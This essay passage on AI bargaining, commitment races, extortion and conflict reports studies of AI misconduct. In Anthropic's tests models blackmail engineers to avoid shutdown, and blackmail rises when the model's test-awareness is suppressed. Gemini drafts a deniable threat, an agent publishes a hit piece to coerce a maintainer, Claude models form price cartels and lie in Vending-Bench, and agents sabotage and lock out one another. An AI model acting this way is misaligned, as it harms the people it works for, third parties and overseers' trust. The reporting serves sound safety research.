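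On a scale where 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, a pair of agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. Pairs with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which standard. The 0.92 pair presumably did well because each agent followed the standard that favoured the other. If so, different standards do harm mainly when each side holds the one that favours itself, as is probably usual among people.

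The researchers also built norm-adaptive agents, which can switch between standards. When a partner departs from the expected behaviour, a norm-adaptive agent first checks whether the partner is following another standard on its list. If so, the agent picks a standard again at random. It punishes the partner only if no listed standard fits. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent adaptive raised the score to 0.69. Two adaptive agents scored 0.91.

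In a simpler game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common. Deployers therefore have a reason to list more than one standard. But an adaptive agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's standard, so deployers also have a reason to list only their favourite.

With the settlements above, two flexible AIs would get about 8 and 5.5 on average, ignoring the time they lose before they match. If only the first is inflexible, they get 10 and 4. If only the second is inflexible, they get 6 and 7. If both are inflexible, they get nothing. This is again a game of Chicken, with inflexibility in place of holding course.

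Stastny and colleagues prove that some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose each AI insists on its preferred settlement but follows a policy that its rival can't exploit. The first AI then can't get more than 6, because otherwise the rival's policy would reward the first AI for refusing (6, 7). Likewise, the second can't get more than 4. Payoffs of 6 and 4 are much better than nothing, but both AIs would prefer a lottery between the two settlements.

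### How current models divide things

Language models usually make moderate demands unless told otherwise. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including one in which two players each demand a share of a prize. When different models played each other, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent, so most pairs of these averages would total no more than the whole prize. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less, which suggests that tests of cooperation are poor predictors of how a model will bargain.

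Some of this moderation may come from a tendency to split things equally. The 2026 paper *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* studied negotiations in which both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds. The outcome was suboptimal in nearly half of those rounds, because the agents had different projects and an unequal division would have served both better.

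Instructions to bargain hard can make agreement rare. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained over road space for different kinds of traffic. When both had aggressive goals, they agreed in 35 per cent of cases if the traffic densities were unequal but in only 7 per cent if they were equal, even though an even split seems the obvious compromise when densities are equal. Agents with fairness-oriented goals agreed more easily but left some road space unallocated.

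### Waiting before committing

The simplest remedy for a commitment race is for the two AIs to agree to make no commitments until they have talked, but each would gain by committing to demand 60 just before the talks.

A trusted registry could enforce the delay. Suppose it published every commitment immediately but kept it provisional for a day. If both AIs registered a demand for 60, the later one could see the clash and withdraw, since 40 is better than the 20 it would get from conflict. This would prevent many accidents, but only if the AIs had no quicker way to bind themselves outside the registry. They would still race to register first.

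An AI might instead avoid learning about its rival until it had chosen its own demand. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this as a way to resist a rival's influence. Its author added a few days later that the argument might have a fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), explains why deliberate ignorance doesn't solve the problem when both sides choose it. If both AIs ignore anything that would weaken their bargaining position, including each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. He makes the same objection to updatelessness, which means following the commitments that a wiser earlier version of oneself would have wanted to make.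 Updatelessness could prevent careless commitments, but two careful agents might still each gamble that the other will give way.

### Fallback commitments

Clifton and colleagues suggest layers of conditional commitments. If the parties' first demands are incompatible, they try a second way of bargaining, then a third if that fails, and so on. Once the demands are fixed, any fallback that both sides prefer to war is an improvement.

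But a fallback that makes clashing demands less damaging can also encourage higher demands. In the game with demands for 40 or 60, suppose a fallback gives each AI 35 instead of 20 when both lock in 60. Locking in 60 is then the better choice if the rival is less than two-thirds likely to do the same, compared with less than one-third without the fallback. The table shows the equilibrium in which both AIs lock in 60 with the same probability.

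| What each gets if both lock in 60 | Chance that both do | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (conflict) | 11% | 46.7 |
| 35 (a wasteful fallback) | 44% | 43.3 |
| 50 (an even split) | 100% | 50 |

The wasteful fallback makes each clash less harmful but leaves both AIs worse off on average, because clashes become four times as common. A fallback that splits evenly wastes nothing, but both AIs then always demand 60, so the fallback determines every outcome. An AI could then hold out for a fallback that gave it 60, and the race would start again over the choice of fallback. Safe Pareto improvements are fallbacks designed to leave the original demands unchanged, so that clashes don't become more common.

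### Refusing some unfair offers

An AI could also discourage unfair demands by sometimes refusing them. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100, and each gets 20 if they fight. One considers 50 fair, but its rival demands 60. If the first AI accepts just under 75 per cent of the time and fights otherwise, the rival can expect slightly less than 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50, so it would do at least as well by asking for half. If the rival demands 60 anyway, the first AI averages about 35, compared with 40 if it always accepted.

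This works well against a rival that knowingly demands more than its fair share, but less well against one that honestly disagrees about what is fair. If the rival sincerely believes that 55 is its fair share, the AI has to refuse slightly more than one time in seven to make that demand unprofitable, so the two would go to war that often over a difference of five points.

DiGiovanni objects that the policy assumes the rival will adapt to it. An AI adopts such a policy so that other parties can't push it around with their demands, and its rival may have locked in 60 for the same reason. The policy removes the problem if nearly every powerful agent adopts it and they agree on what is fair, but he sees no strong reason to expect that.

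Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a rule that lets agents disagree about fairness without fighting. An agent accepts a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. In his example, two agents get 8 each if they fail to agree. The first thinks a fair deal gives them 12 each, while the second thinks it gives the first 11 and the second 13. They could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second, which gives each less than the other considered fair for it, so neither gains by holding to its own standard.

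A commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal suggested giving each agent exactly what the other considers fair, which would mean payoffs of 11 and 12. Both agents would do better, and the result matches the limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived for policies that can't be exploited. Another commenter replied that each agent could then lower the other's payoff without lowering its own, whereas under Yudkowsky's proposal, an agent that insists on a more selfish standard always lowers its own payoff.

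The agents still have to agree to use the procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy, which expects Friendly to back down if the alternative is war. Clippy may refuse to take part, because Friendly could safely demand more once both knew that a disagreement wouldn't lead to war. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which may be harder than proving what it will do.

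DiGiovanni nevertheless expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of rivals will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. He worries that AI systems may have to bargain over enormous stakes before they are good at bargaining.

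## Coercion: threats, extortion and the cost of carrying them out

In extortion, one party creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, then offers to remove it for a price. A criminal group that locks a hospital's records, for example, has no use for the records themselves. This differs from a dispute in which two AIs each demand 60 per cent of a resource, because both AIs want the resource.

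A compellent threat combines a demand, a harm to the target, a downside for whoever inflicts that harm, and a reason for the target to believe the threat. In the hospital's case, these are the ransom, the lost records, the risk of prosecution and perhaps the group's history of wiping other victims' files. Making the threat credible is usually the hardest part, because carrying it out after the target has refused has a downside for the threatener and no direct benefit.

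Schelling observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that brute force succeeds when someone uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best as a threat that is not carried out. An army can take a town by force, but hurting the townspeople will not make them comply unless they think complying will end the harm.

### When threats pay

Suppose an extortionist demands 20 from a target, threatens a harm of 50, and would have to spend 5 to inflict it.

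| Outcome | Extortionist | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target pays | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the extortionist backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat | −5 | −50 | −55 |

A successful threat transfers 20 from one party to the other, and the only loss is whatever the two spent beforehand on attack and defence. If the threatener instead carries out the threat, both end up worse off than if nobody had made it.

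The target does better by paying 20 than by risking a loss of 50 if it thinks the chance of harm after a refusal is above 40 per cent. But an extortionist who is free to choose after a refusal would save 5 by not carrying out the threat, and a target who knows this won't pay. The extortionist therefore needs to commit itself in advance or have a reputation to protect. Giving up 5 to protect its reputation is worthwhile if this raises the chance that the next target pays 20 by more than 25 percentage points.

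The target must also believe that paying will prevent the harm. If the extortionist might do the damage anyway, paying makes sense only if it lowers the risk of harm by more than 40 percentage points.

Now suppose the extortionist has bound itself to carry out every threat that fails, and a share *r* of targets refuse. It earns 20(1 − *r*) − 5*r* = 20 − 25*r* per threat on average, so threats are profitable if fewer than 80 per cent of targets refuse.

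| Share of targets that refuse | Extortionist's average gain | Average loss to both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 38.5 |
| 90% | −2.5, so it makes no threats | 0 |

If an extortionist threatens 100 targets and 70 resist, it collects 600 from the 30 who pay and spends 350 hurting the rest. It makes a profit of 250, while the targets lose 4,100 in total. As more targets resist, the total damage grows until resistance passes 80 per cent, when the threats stop because they are no longer profitable.

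### Deterrence, compellence and extortion

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes threats by who has to act. Deterrence keeps someone from starting something, while compellence makes them do something. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the decision to collide belongs to whoever comes along. Making the parked car move is harder, because the approaching driver must build up so much speed that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

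This is why compellence often means starting the harm and continuing until the target gives in. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, contrary to Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left, and the pressure worked. The threatener has to be able to sustain the harm for as long as it takes. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, since nobody has to carry it out if it works.

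An extortionist demands something it has no right to, and would have no reason to inflict the harm if it didn't hope to gain by the threat. Truman's demand was compellent but hardly extortion, because the supplies were American and the French had no agreed claim to the valley. Extortion can also be deterrent, as when someone blackmails a witness to keep them from testifying.

### Refusing to give in

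An extortionist who knows that a target will never give in, and who is still free to decide whether to threaten it, has no reason to do so. A policy of refusal can therefore protect a target without any loss to the target.

A policy of refusing to pay works best when extortionists can tell who follows it. A target that pays 20 every year has lost 60 after three years, while one that refuses loses 50 once if the threats then stop. If extortionists can't tell targets apart, refusing mostly protects others. A target that refuses when the threat is binding loses 50 instead of 20, while all targets share the benefit of making extortion less profitable, so the targets face a social dilemma. A law against paying could help, though some would pay in secret.

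Extortionists may also doubt the policy. In the example, a threat is worth making if the extortionist sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the target will pay, and a target that would give in has reason to claim that it wouldn't. Schelling argues that words alone rarely commit anyone. He describes a Swiss order of April 1940, distributed to every soldier, to treat any instruction to stop resisting an attack as enemy propaganda. Such an order makes surrender harder to arrange, even for a government that has changed its mind.

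If the extortionist committed to its threat before it learned of the policy, refusal leads to the full loss of 55. The target therefore tries to become known for refusing before anyone commits to threatening it, which is another commitment race. Concern for reputation can keep both sides from backing down. Schelling explains that the United States felt it had to hold Berlin because the Soviets would otherwise have doubted its commitments elsewhere. Likewise, a target may refuse a threat it believes in order to discourage later ones, and the extortionist may carry out the threat to protect its own reputation.

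Refusal doesn't remove the incentive if the extortionist gains from the harm itself. A thief who can sell stolen files for 5 makes money even if every victim refuses. A spiteful agent might also enjoy the damage. Surrogate goals are a proposal for limiting the damage when refusal fails, and would direct threats at something harmless.

### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organisation's data and demand money, and their victims have become much less willing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites figures from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency analysis company, showing that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 28.8 per cent in 2025. Yet claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025, the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000, and total revenue barely changed. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks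 surge* puts that revenue at about $820 million.

This is close to the example with 70 per cent resistance. The gangs can probably still profit at a higher refusal rate than the extortionist in that example, because publishing stolen files costs very little. If carrying out the threat in the example cost 1 instead of 5, threats would remain profitable until about 95 per cent of targets refused.

Many victims refuse because paying buys them little. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a company that advises extortion victims, describes a similar case from June 2026. A gang called Icarus stole customer data from the software company Klue, and someone reportedly paid to have it deleted, but a separate criminal group had samples of the data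 and the victims' names. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen their data without locking it.

Some attackers have responded by asking for less. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira gang attacked many medium-sized companies cheaply, and got paid more often than average by making lower demands. Others look for victims with more to lose. The Silent Ransom group stole confidential files from law firms, sometimes by sending people disguised as IT staff into the offices. A few very large payments raised the average payment among Coveware's clients to about $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, although the median fell to $150,000.

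Coveware argues, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, that every refusal to pay deprives attackers of money. That is surely right, since the gangs would have earned much more from the same attacks at 2022 payment rates. But extortion remains profitable despite the refusals. The rise in attacks is harder to interpret, because gangs have reason to exaggerate their victim counts.

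### Threats that do good

Some threats leave people better off overall, including many of the threats used to enforce laws. Suppose a factory gains 20 by dumping waste that costs a town 60. The town threatens to close the factory, which would cost the factory 50 and the town 5. These are the same numbers as in the extortion example, and the factory will stop dumping if it thinks the town is more than 40 per cent likely to carry out the threat. Successful extortion only transfers value, whereas this threat, if it works, leaves the two sides 40 better off in total, because the factory gives up 20 and the town is spared 60.

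Threats also support cooperation between equals, as in the Grim strategy for repeated games, and a contract is more reliable if a court will enforce it. People set penalties for themselves to help them keep to a plan.

An agent that ignored every threat would lose these benefits, and other agents would have to protect themselves from it in some other way. A better policy would be to resist extortion but respond to legitimate enforcement. To tell the two apart, the agent could ask whether the other side would have reason to act even with no hope of a concession. The town would want to stop the dumping in any case, whereas the gang values the hospital's records only as leverage.

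In real cases, it is less clear whether a threat is extortion. Suppose a state threatens to destroy a rival's data centre unless the rival abandons an AI project that the state considers dangerous. The state may see this as self-defence, while the rival sees it as an attempt to extort a monopoly. If the rival refuses and the state attacks, both on principle, they end up in the same position as the AIs that disagreed about fairness.

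### Why concern for others can attract threats

Caring about strangers makes a target vulnerable to threats against them. Suppose an extortionist can't reach its target but can make 50 strangers lose 1 unit each. A selfish target would ignore the threat, but one that minded each stranger's loss as much as its own would sacrifice up to 50 units to prevent it. The extortionist can look for the people who are easiest to hurt and increase the threat by finding more of them.

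In the preface to Clifton's agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected future suffering. A reviewer of the agenda replied that an AI indifferent to people is a more likely danger, and one that researchers can work on more directly. The reviewer agreed that conflict and carried-out threats were the most plausible way for AI to cause suffering deliberately, though neither the reviewer nor the Center gave a probability.

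Altruism can also be a reason to refuse. Suppose a target must pay 20 or lose 50, and the payment would fund attacks on two more people, who would lose 20 each. A selfish target would pay, because it would lose only 20 instead of 50. An altruist would also count the other victims' losses, which bring the total to 60 if it pays, and would refuse. Altruists therefore make good targets mainly when the threatened harm is very large compared with the demand, or when the extortionist doubts that they could let others suffer.

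### How AI could change extortion

AI reduces the work needed to prepare threats. At 70 per cent resistance, the extortionist in the example earns 2.5 per threat, so a threat wouldn't be worthwhile if finding the victim's weak point took work worth 4. It would be if AI agents cut that to 1. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib, warns that one person with a hundred agents could harass or blackmail thousands of people, possibly without anyone being able to trace who was behind it.

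AI could also make extortion more precise. If an extortionist could predict perfectly which 30 of the 100 targets would pay, they would threaten only those 30, collect 600 and never have to hurt anyone. Better prediction would benefit targets that really do refuse, since extortionists would leave them alone, but it would make the rest worse off.

Greater powers of commitment could make compellence work more like deterrence. If an AI were set to release stolen files at midnight, and nobody could call it off unless the target paid, the last decision would be the target's. An AI might also be able to prove that it would delete the files after payment. LockBit's victims never had such proof, and more of them might have paid if they had. Extortion would then do less damage, but it would also be more profitable and so attract more extortionists.

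If software can suffer, an extortionist could also create its own hostages, as many as its computers could run. Threats against them could do far more damage than any human kidnapping. In the example, raising the harm from 50 to 500 would let the extortionist demand up to 200 from a target that put the chance of harm at 40 per cent.

### Blackmail and threats by current models

In 2025, Anthropic published tests set in fictional workplaces, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

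In *Teaching Claude Why*, a more technical account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the problem to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and included hardly any practice at acting through software tools. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent after it was trained on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma worked as well with far less data, and also improved its behaviour in a broader set of tests.

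A model may get a perfect score partly because it recognises the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signs that it knew it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released Claude models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like this one, so later models might do better.

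A model that never blackmails anyone for its own sake may still help a person do it. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a user wanted a fellow board member's vote and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for confidential material about him. The model found a restricted personnel note about an undisclosed relationship and drafted a veiled threat, which it described as "entirely deniable". This was a single run from a deliberate search for failures, so it doesn't show how common such help is. Training against self-interested blackmail might not prevent it, though, because the model was doing roughly what its user wanted.

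Shambaugh's own case happened outside a test, in February 2026, when he rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to matplotlib and the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The attack was badly designed as coercion, because the agent had already done much of the damage and had less left to threaten him with. In the days afterwards, Shambaugh couldn't tell whether a person had told the agent to do it. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent.

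Threats between AI models have mostly failed in simulations of nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 games. After one side took a nuclear step (anything from a warning signal to an attack), the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to rely on its restraint and exploited it. GPT-5.2 lost all of those games against the other two models, despite having the stronger nuclear arsenal.

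These results fit the idea that a target known to give in will face more pressure. But the game exaggerates the rewards of aggression, because every match had a winner, even those that ended in nuclear war, and no real cities were at risk.

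## Aggressive dispositions: how training creates them and how current agents behave in conflict

Most of the parties described so far would rather not fight. An extortionist hopes its target will pay, and countries A and B want land rather than war. But an AI system might have preferences that make fighting more attractive or settling less so. Clifton and colleagues call these conflict-prone preferences, because they shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. Their examples include spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk.

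### How spite narrows the bargaining range

A spiteful agent will accept a loss in order to make another agent worse off. A simple way to model this is to subtract a fraction *s* of the rival's payoff from the agent's own:

utility = own payoff − *s* × rival's payoff.

If *s* is 0, the agent gives no weight to its rival's payoff, and if *s* is 1, it weighs a gain for its rival as heavily as an equal loss of its own.

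In the dispute over land worth 100, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Suppose *s* is 0.5 for both. War then has a utility of 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 35 for A. If A gets land worth *x* and B gets the rest, A's utility is *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*), or 1.5*x* − 50, which is above 35 only if A gets more than 56.7. By the same calculation, B prefers a split to war only if A gets less than 63.3.

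| *s* for both countries | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 54 to 66 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 to 63.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 58.6 to 61.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | None | 0 |

The width is 20(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). When *s* is 1, each country cares only about how far ahead or behind it is. A finishes 20 ahead whether the countries fight or agree to a 60–40 split, so neither has a reason to prefer the split, even though a war would destroy 20 of what they have.

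A narrow bargaining range makes the other causes of war more dangerous. Without spite, A and B can still settle if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 120 per cent. When *s* is 0.5, the limit falls to about 107 per cent. If A puts its chances at 60 per cent and B puts its own at 50, the total is 110 per cent, so this level of spite rules out a deal they could otherwise have made.

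If only A is spiteful, the range never closes, because A also enjoys seeing B give up land in a settlement. With *s* at 1 for A and 0 for B, the range runs from 60 to 70. It closes only when the product of the two countries' values of *s* reaches 1. In the earlier example of a country that hated its neighbour, hatred on one side was enough to rule out a deal because the example included only the harm done by war.

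Spite can therefore be an advantage. If the two countries always settled in the middle of the range, A's spite would raise its share from 60 to 65, as long as B could see it. The spite works like a commitment to a higher demand, and a developer who wanted a tough negotiator might be pleased with the result. But if B's developer did the same, almost no deal would be acceptable to both sides.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two such agents that want different settlements behave like the AIs that each locked in a demand for 60. But these agents never chose to make a commitment, so a rule that delayed commitments until after talks wouldn't help.

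A taste for risk makes war attractive because war is a gamble. Suppose each country would accept a fixed share instead of fighting only if that share were worth 10 more than its average result from war. A would hold out for 60 and B for 40, leaving only one possible split. But both would still prefer a lottery with the same odds to war, since it offers the same gamble without the destruction. A taste for risk should do less harm than spite if the two countries can bind themselves to the lottery's result.

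Clifton and colleagues think it quite unlikely that an AI would see no downside to conflict. Milder forms of these preferences seem more plausible, and they matter mainly because smaller mistakes about strength or fairness could then lead to conflict.

### How competition can reward harming a rival

Training can produce a spiteful AI even if nobody wants one. Suppose two agents would each score 10 points if left alone, and either can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3.

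| Scores | The rival leaves it alone | The rival sabotages it |
|---|---|---|
| **It leaves the rival alone** | 10 to 10 | 7 to 9 |
| **It sabotages the rival** | 9 to 7 | 6 to 6 |

An agent that maximizes its own score has no reason to sabotage the other agent, because sabotage always lowers its own score by 1. But if the developer keeps whichever agent scores higher, sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it raises an agent's score relative to its rival's by 2. Both agents then sabotage each other and end up with 6. The ranking alone created this conflict. A developer who looked only at which agent won might not notice that both scores had fallen.

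Rewarding an agent for its own score minus its rival's is the same as setting *s* to 1, the value at which the bargaining range closes. The effect is weaker in larger groups if each act of sabotage hits only one rival. If the reward is an agent's score minus the average score of the others, sabotaging one of two others lowers that average by 1.5, which outweighs the saboteur's own loss of 1, but sabotaging one of ten lowers it by only 0.3. Sabotage that hurts everyone else, such as blocking a shared computer system, would be worthwhile in a group of any size. If only the top agent survives, harming the closest competitor may also be worthwhile, even in a large group.

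Evolutionary theorists have studied this kind of selection since at least 1970, when W. D. Hamilton wrote about spite in animals. Clifton and colleagues draw on that work and on later research into how aggression towards outsiders could evolve. They suggest that similar pressures could appear in AI training, though an agent that learned to sabotage rivals in one game might not do the same in a negotiation with different rewards.

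AI systems might also learn a readiness to fight from people. A system that learns what people want by watching them bargain could copy their mistakes, including ones they would reject on reflection. Preferences are especially hard to infer from bargaining, because what a person does also depends on what they expect the other side to do.

Developers could find and remove training tasks that reward harming others. This is difficult to do without making the agents less competitive, as one developer has already found.

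### The vending-machine business

The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In this test, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

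According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) pursued a higher balance by forming price cartels, lying about paying refunds and using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, traces part of the problem to training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents. It found that this inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 behaved better but was worse at business, because it was easier to cheat and got poorer deals from other agents. At maximum reasoning effort it ended the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers.

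Long reasoning probably also caused some of the fall in earnings. With less reasoning, Opus 4.8 made $5,787, much closer to the $7,971 that Opus 4.7 made at the same setting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning used up the space the model had for remembering earlier events.

Opus 4.8 still fixed prices without the training, though less often than earlier models, and it frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. In one run it considered whether it was colluding, concluded that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. When it refused to do something unethical, the usual reason seemed to be the risk of being caught. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, therefore overstates the improvement, and goes further than Anthropic does, when it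 says that the bad behaviour "disappeared" once Anthropic removed the training.

The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from removing that training, because Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Still, Anthropic's account is good evidence that training a model to withstand hostile agents can make it less honest.

The tactics soon returned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so it could control the competitor's prices. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Cartels could also be fragile. In a later contest covered by Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

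The table draws on Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The balances are averages from runs without competitors, and the cartel results come from the competitive version.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
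| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Never colluded, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. Yet it also told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about 0.79 times the prices it had actually paid. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up, so bad memory doesn't explain these false prices. Honesty about prices and refusal to collude seem to be separate habits, and a developer that fixes one may not fix the other.

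GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did so without lying, so dishonesty isn't necessary for success in this business. That is encouraging, but other developers can't learn from it how to train a model that is both tough and honest.

None of this is strong evidence of spite, because the models were told to make as much money as possible and their misconduct mostly served that aim. A cartel is cooperation at the customers' expense, and threatening a price war protects its profits. A spiteful agent would cut its prices to ruin a competitor even if it lost money overall.

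Developers will probably keep trying to make agents harder to deceive, because some are still very trusting. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned that any scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

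### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also turn on each other when nobody has trained them to compete and they have nothing to gain from a rival's loss. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment based on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could succeed. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

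Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own. They blocked each other's access, shut down each other's programs and disguised what they were doing. Their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended.

| Outcome | What happened |
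|---|---|
| Force | An agent ended the conflict by locking others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or settle in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict had not ended by any of these routes |

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

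The agents made peace when they realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left messages explaining the problem, removed the harmful code and asked a person to step in. Some apologised, and one Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. Anthropic says the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, happened because these models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

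This looks more like the security dilemma than spite. Each agent disabled the others to protect its own work, and the others took this as proof of hostility. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking out the other two and recognised that this was "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable, much as a state might weigh a preventive attack.

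Private information also contributed to the conflict. Each agent knew its own instructions but not the others'. Unlike the parties in Fearon's examples, none of the agents would have lost much by revealing what they knew, and a short message at the start might have prevented most of the damage. Fighting could not resolve the underlying problem, which was that their instructions contradicted each other.

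In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a tournament. They measured how well the program ran in each language and let the winner keep it. In one case, the agent working in Rust suggested a performance test it expected to win, while worrying that the others would see it as "metric shopping". It won, and the other two gave up their assignments.

The tournament worked much like the war simulator that Clifton imagined, since it picked a winner without further fighting. The losers accepted the result even though nothing forced them to. But they were copies of one model with little of their own at stake, which makes conceding easier than it would be for two countries. They also abandoned what their users had asked for. A company might object if its agent gave away a contract because a rival's software ran faster.

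Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more restrained. The Mythos models often managed to lock the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively, and a more capable model can use force sooner. Mythos 5's 98 per cent truce rate overstates its restraint, because it includes some runs in which one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Little harm is done when an agent on a test machine restores access an hour later, but an attack on a power grid or an army's communications may be impossible to undo.

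But the results do show some progress. The newer models could end fights that the older ones got stuck in, which matters a great deal if the damage grows with time. The final outcomes don't show whether the newer models are also less likely to start a fight.

Using copies of one model may have affected the results in either direction, because copies tend to think alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work exactly the same name. Three copies may escalate together quickly, but they may also easily agree on a truce, because a proposal that seems fair to one will probably seem fair to the others. Stastny and colleagues' bargaining games suggest that a group of models from different companies could be less predictable.

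### Simulated military crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries that could negotiate, arm themselves or attack each other. They tested five models, all now far out of date. All five tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

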